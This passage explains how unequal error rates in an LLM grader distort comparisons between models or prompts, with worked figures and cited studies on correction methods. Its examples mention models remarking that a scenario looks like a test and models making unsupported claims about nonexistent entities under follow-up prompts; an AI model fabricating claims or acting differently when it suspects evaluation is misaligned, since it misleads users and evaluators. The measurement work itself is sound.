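Comparing models requires the extra assumption that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for each. The difference between two models' flagged rates is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so an imperfect grader that is better than chance shrinks the difference but keeps its direction. If the grader's error rates differ between models, the flagged rates can differ even when the true rates are equal.

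Suppose models A and B each state a factor in 20% of rationales. A writes "this looks like a test", and the grader catches 90% of its statements. B uses less familiar words, and the grader catches 60%. The grader's specificity is 98% for both.

| | Model A | Model B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True stated rate | 20% | 20% | None |
| Flagged rate | 19.6% | 13.6% | 6.0 points |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity, 75% | 24.1% | 15.9% | 8.2 points |
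| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 20% | 20% | None |

Using one average sensitivity for both models makes the false gap larger, but it is tempting because it needs only one hand-labelled sample.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a severe real example in which a grader scored Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

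The same problem can arise when comparing two prompts given to the same model. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then tested whether various follow-up messages led them to make unsupported claims. On a balanced sample, the automatic grader had an F1 score of 0.92, but its false-flag rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six kinds of prompt. With only 48 responses for each prompt, some of that spread may be due to chance.

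For one comparison, Crayton had a second language model label the same 300 cases under both prompts. Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic grader, and by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, according to the second model. There were no human labels, so the second model could be wrong too, but a result that depends this much on the grader isn't safe to report.

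Crayton also corrected another comparison using separate error rates for each prompt. This reduced the raw difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The second model's direct labels gave a difference of 7.0 points. Labelling the same cases under both prompts was much more informative than estimating error rates from 48 responses per prompt.

A high agreement score can't replace this check. In simulations, Arawjo found that tests run on raw grader scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement with people was "almost perfect". For yes/no labels, some risk remained even at high kappa. Even a small difference in the grader's errors between two conditions will look statistically significant if the grader grades enough cases.

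Showing that a grader treats two conditions alike takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false-flag rates, when those rates are around 20–30%, requires about 292 responses per condition that should not be flagged. Measuring the difference between the conditions directly, by having people read matched samples from both, can therefore take fewer labels.
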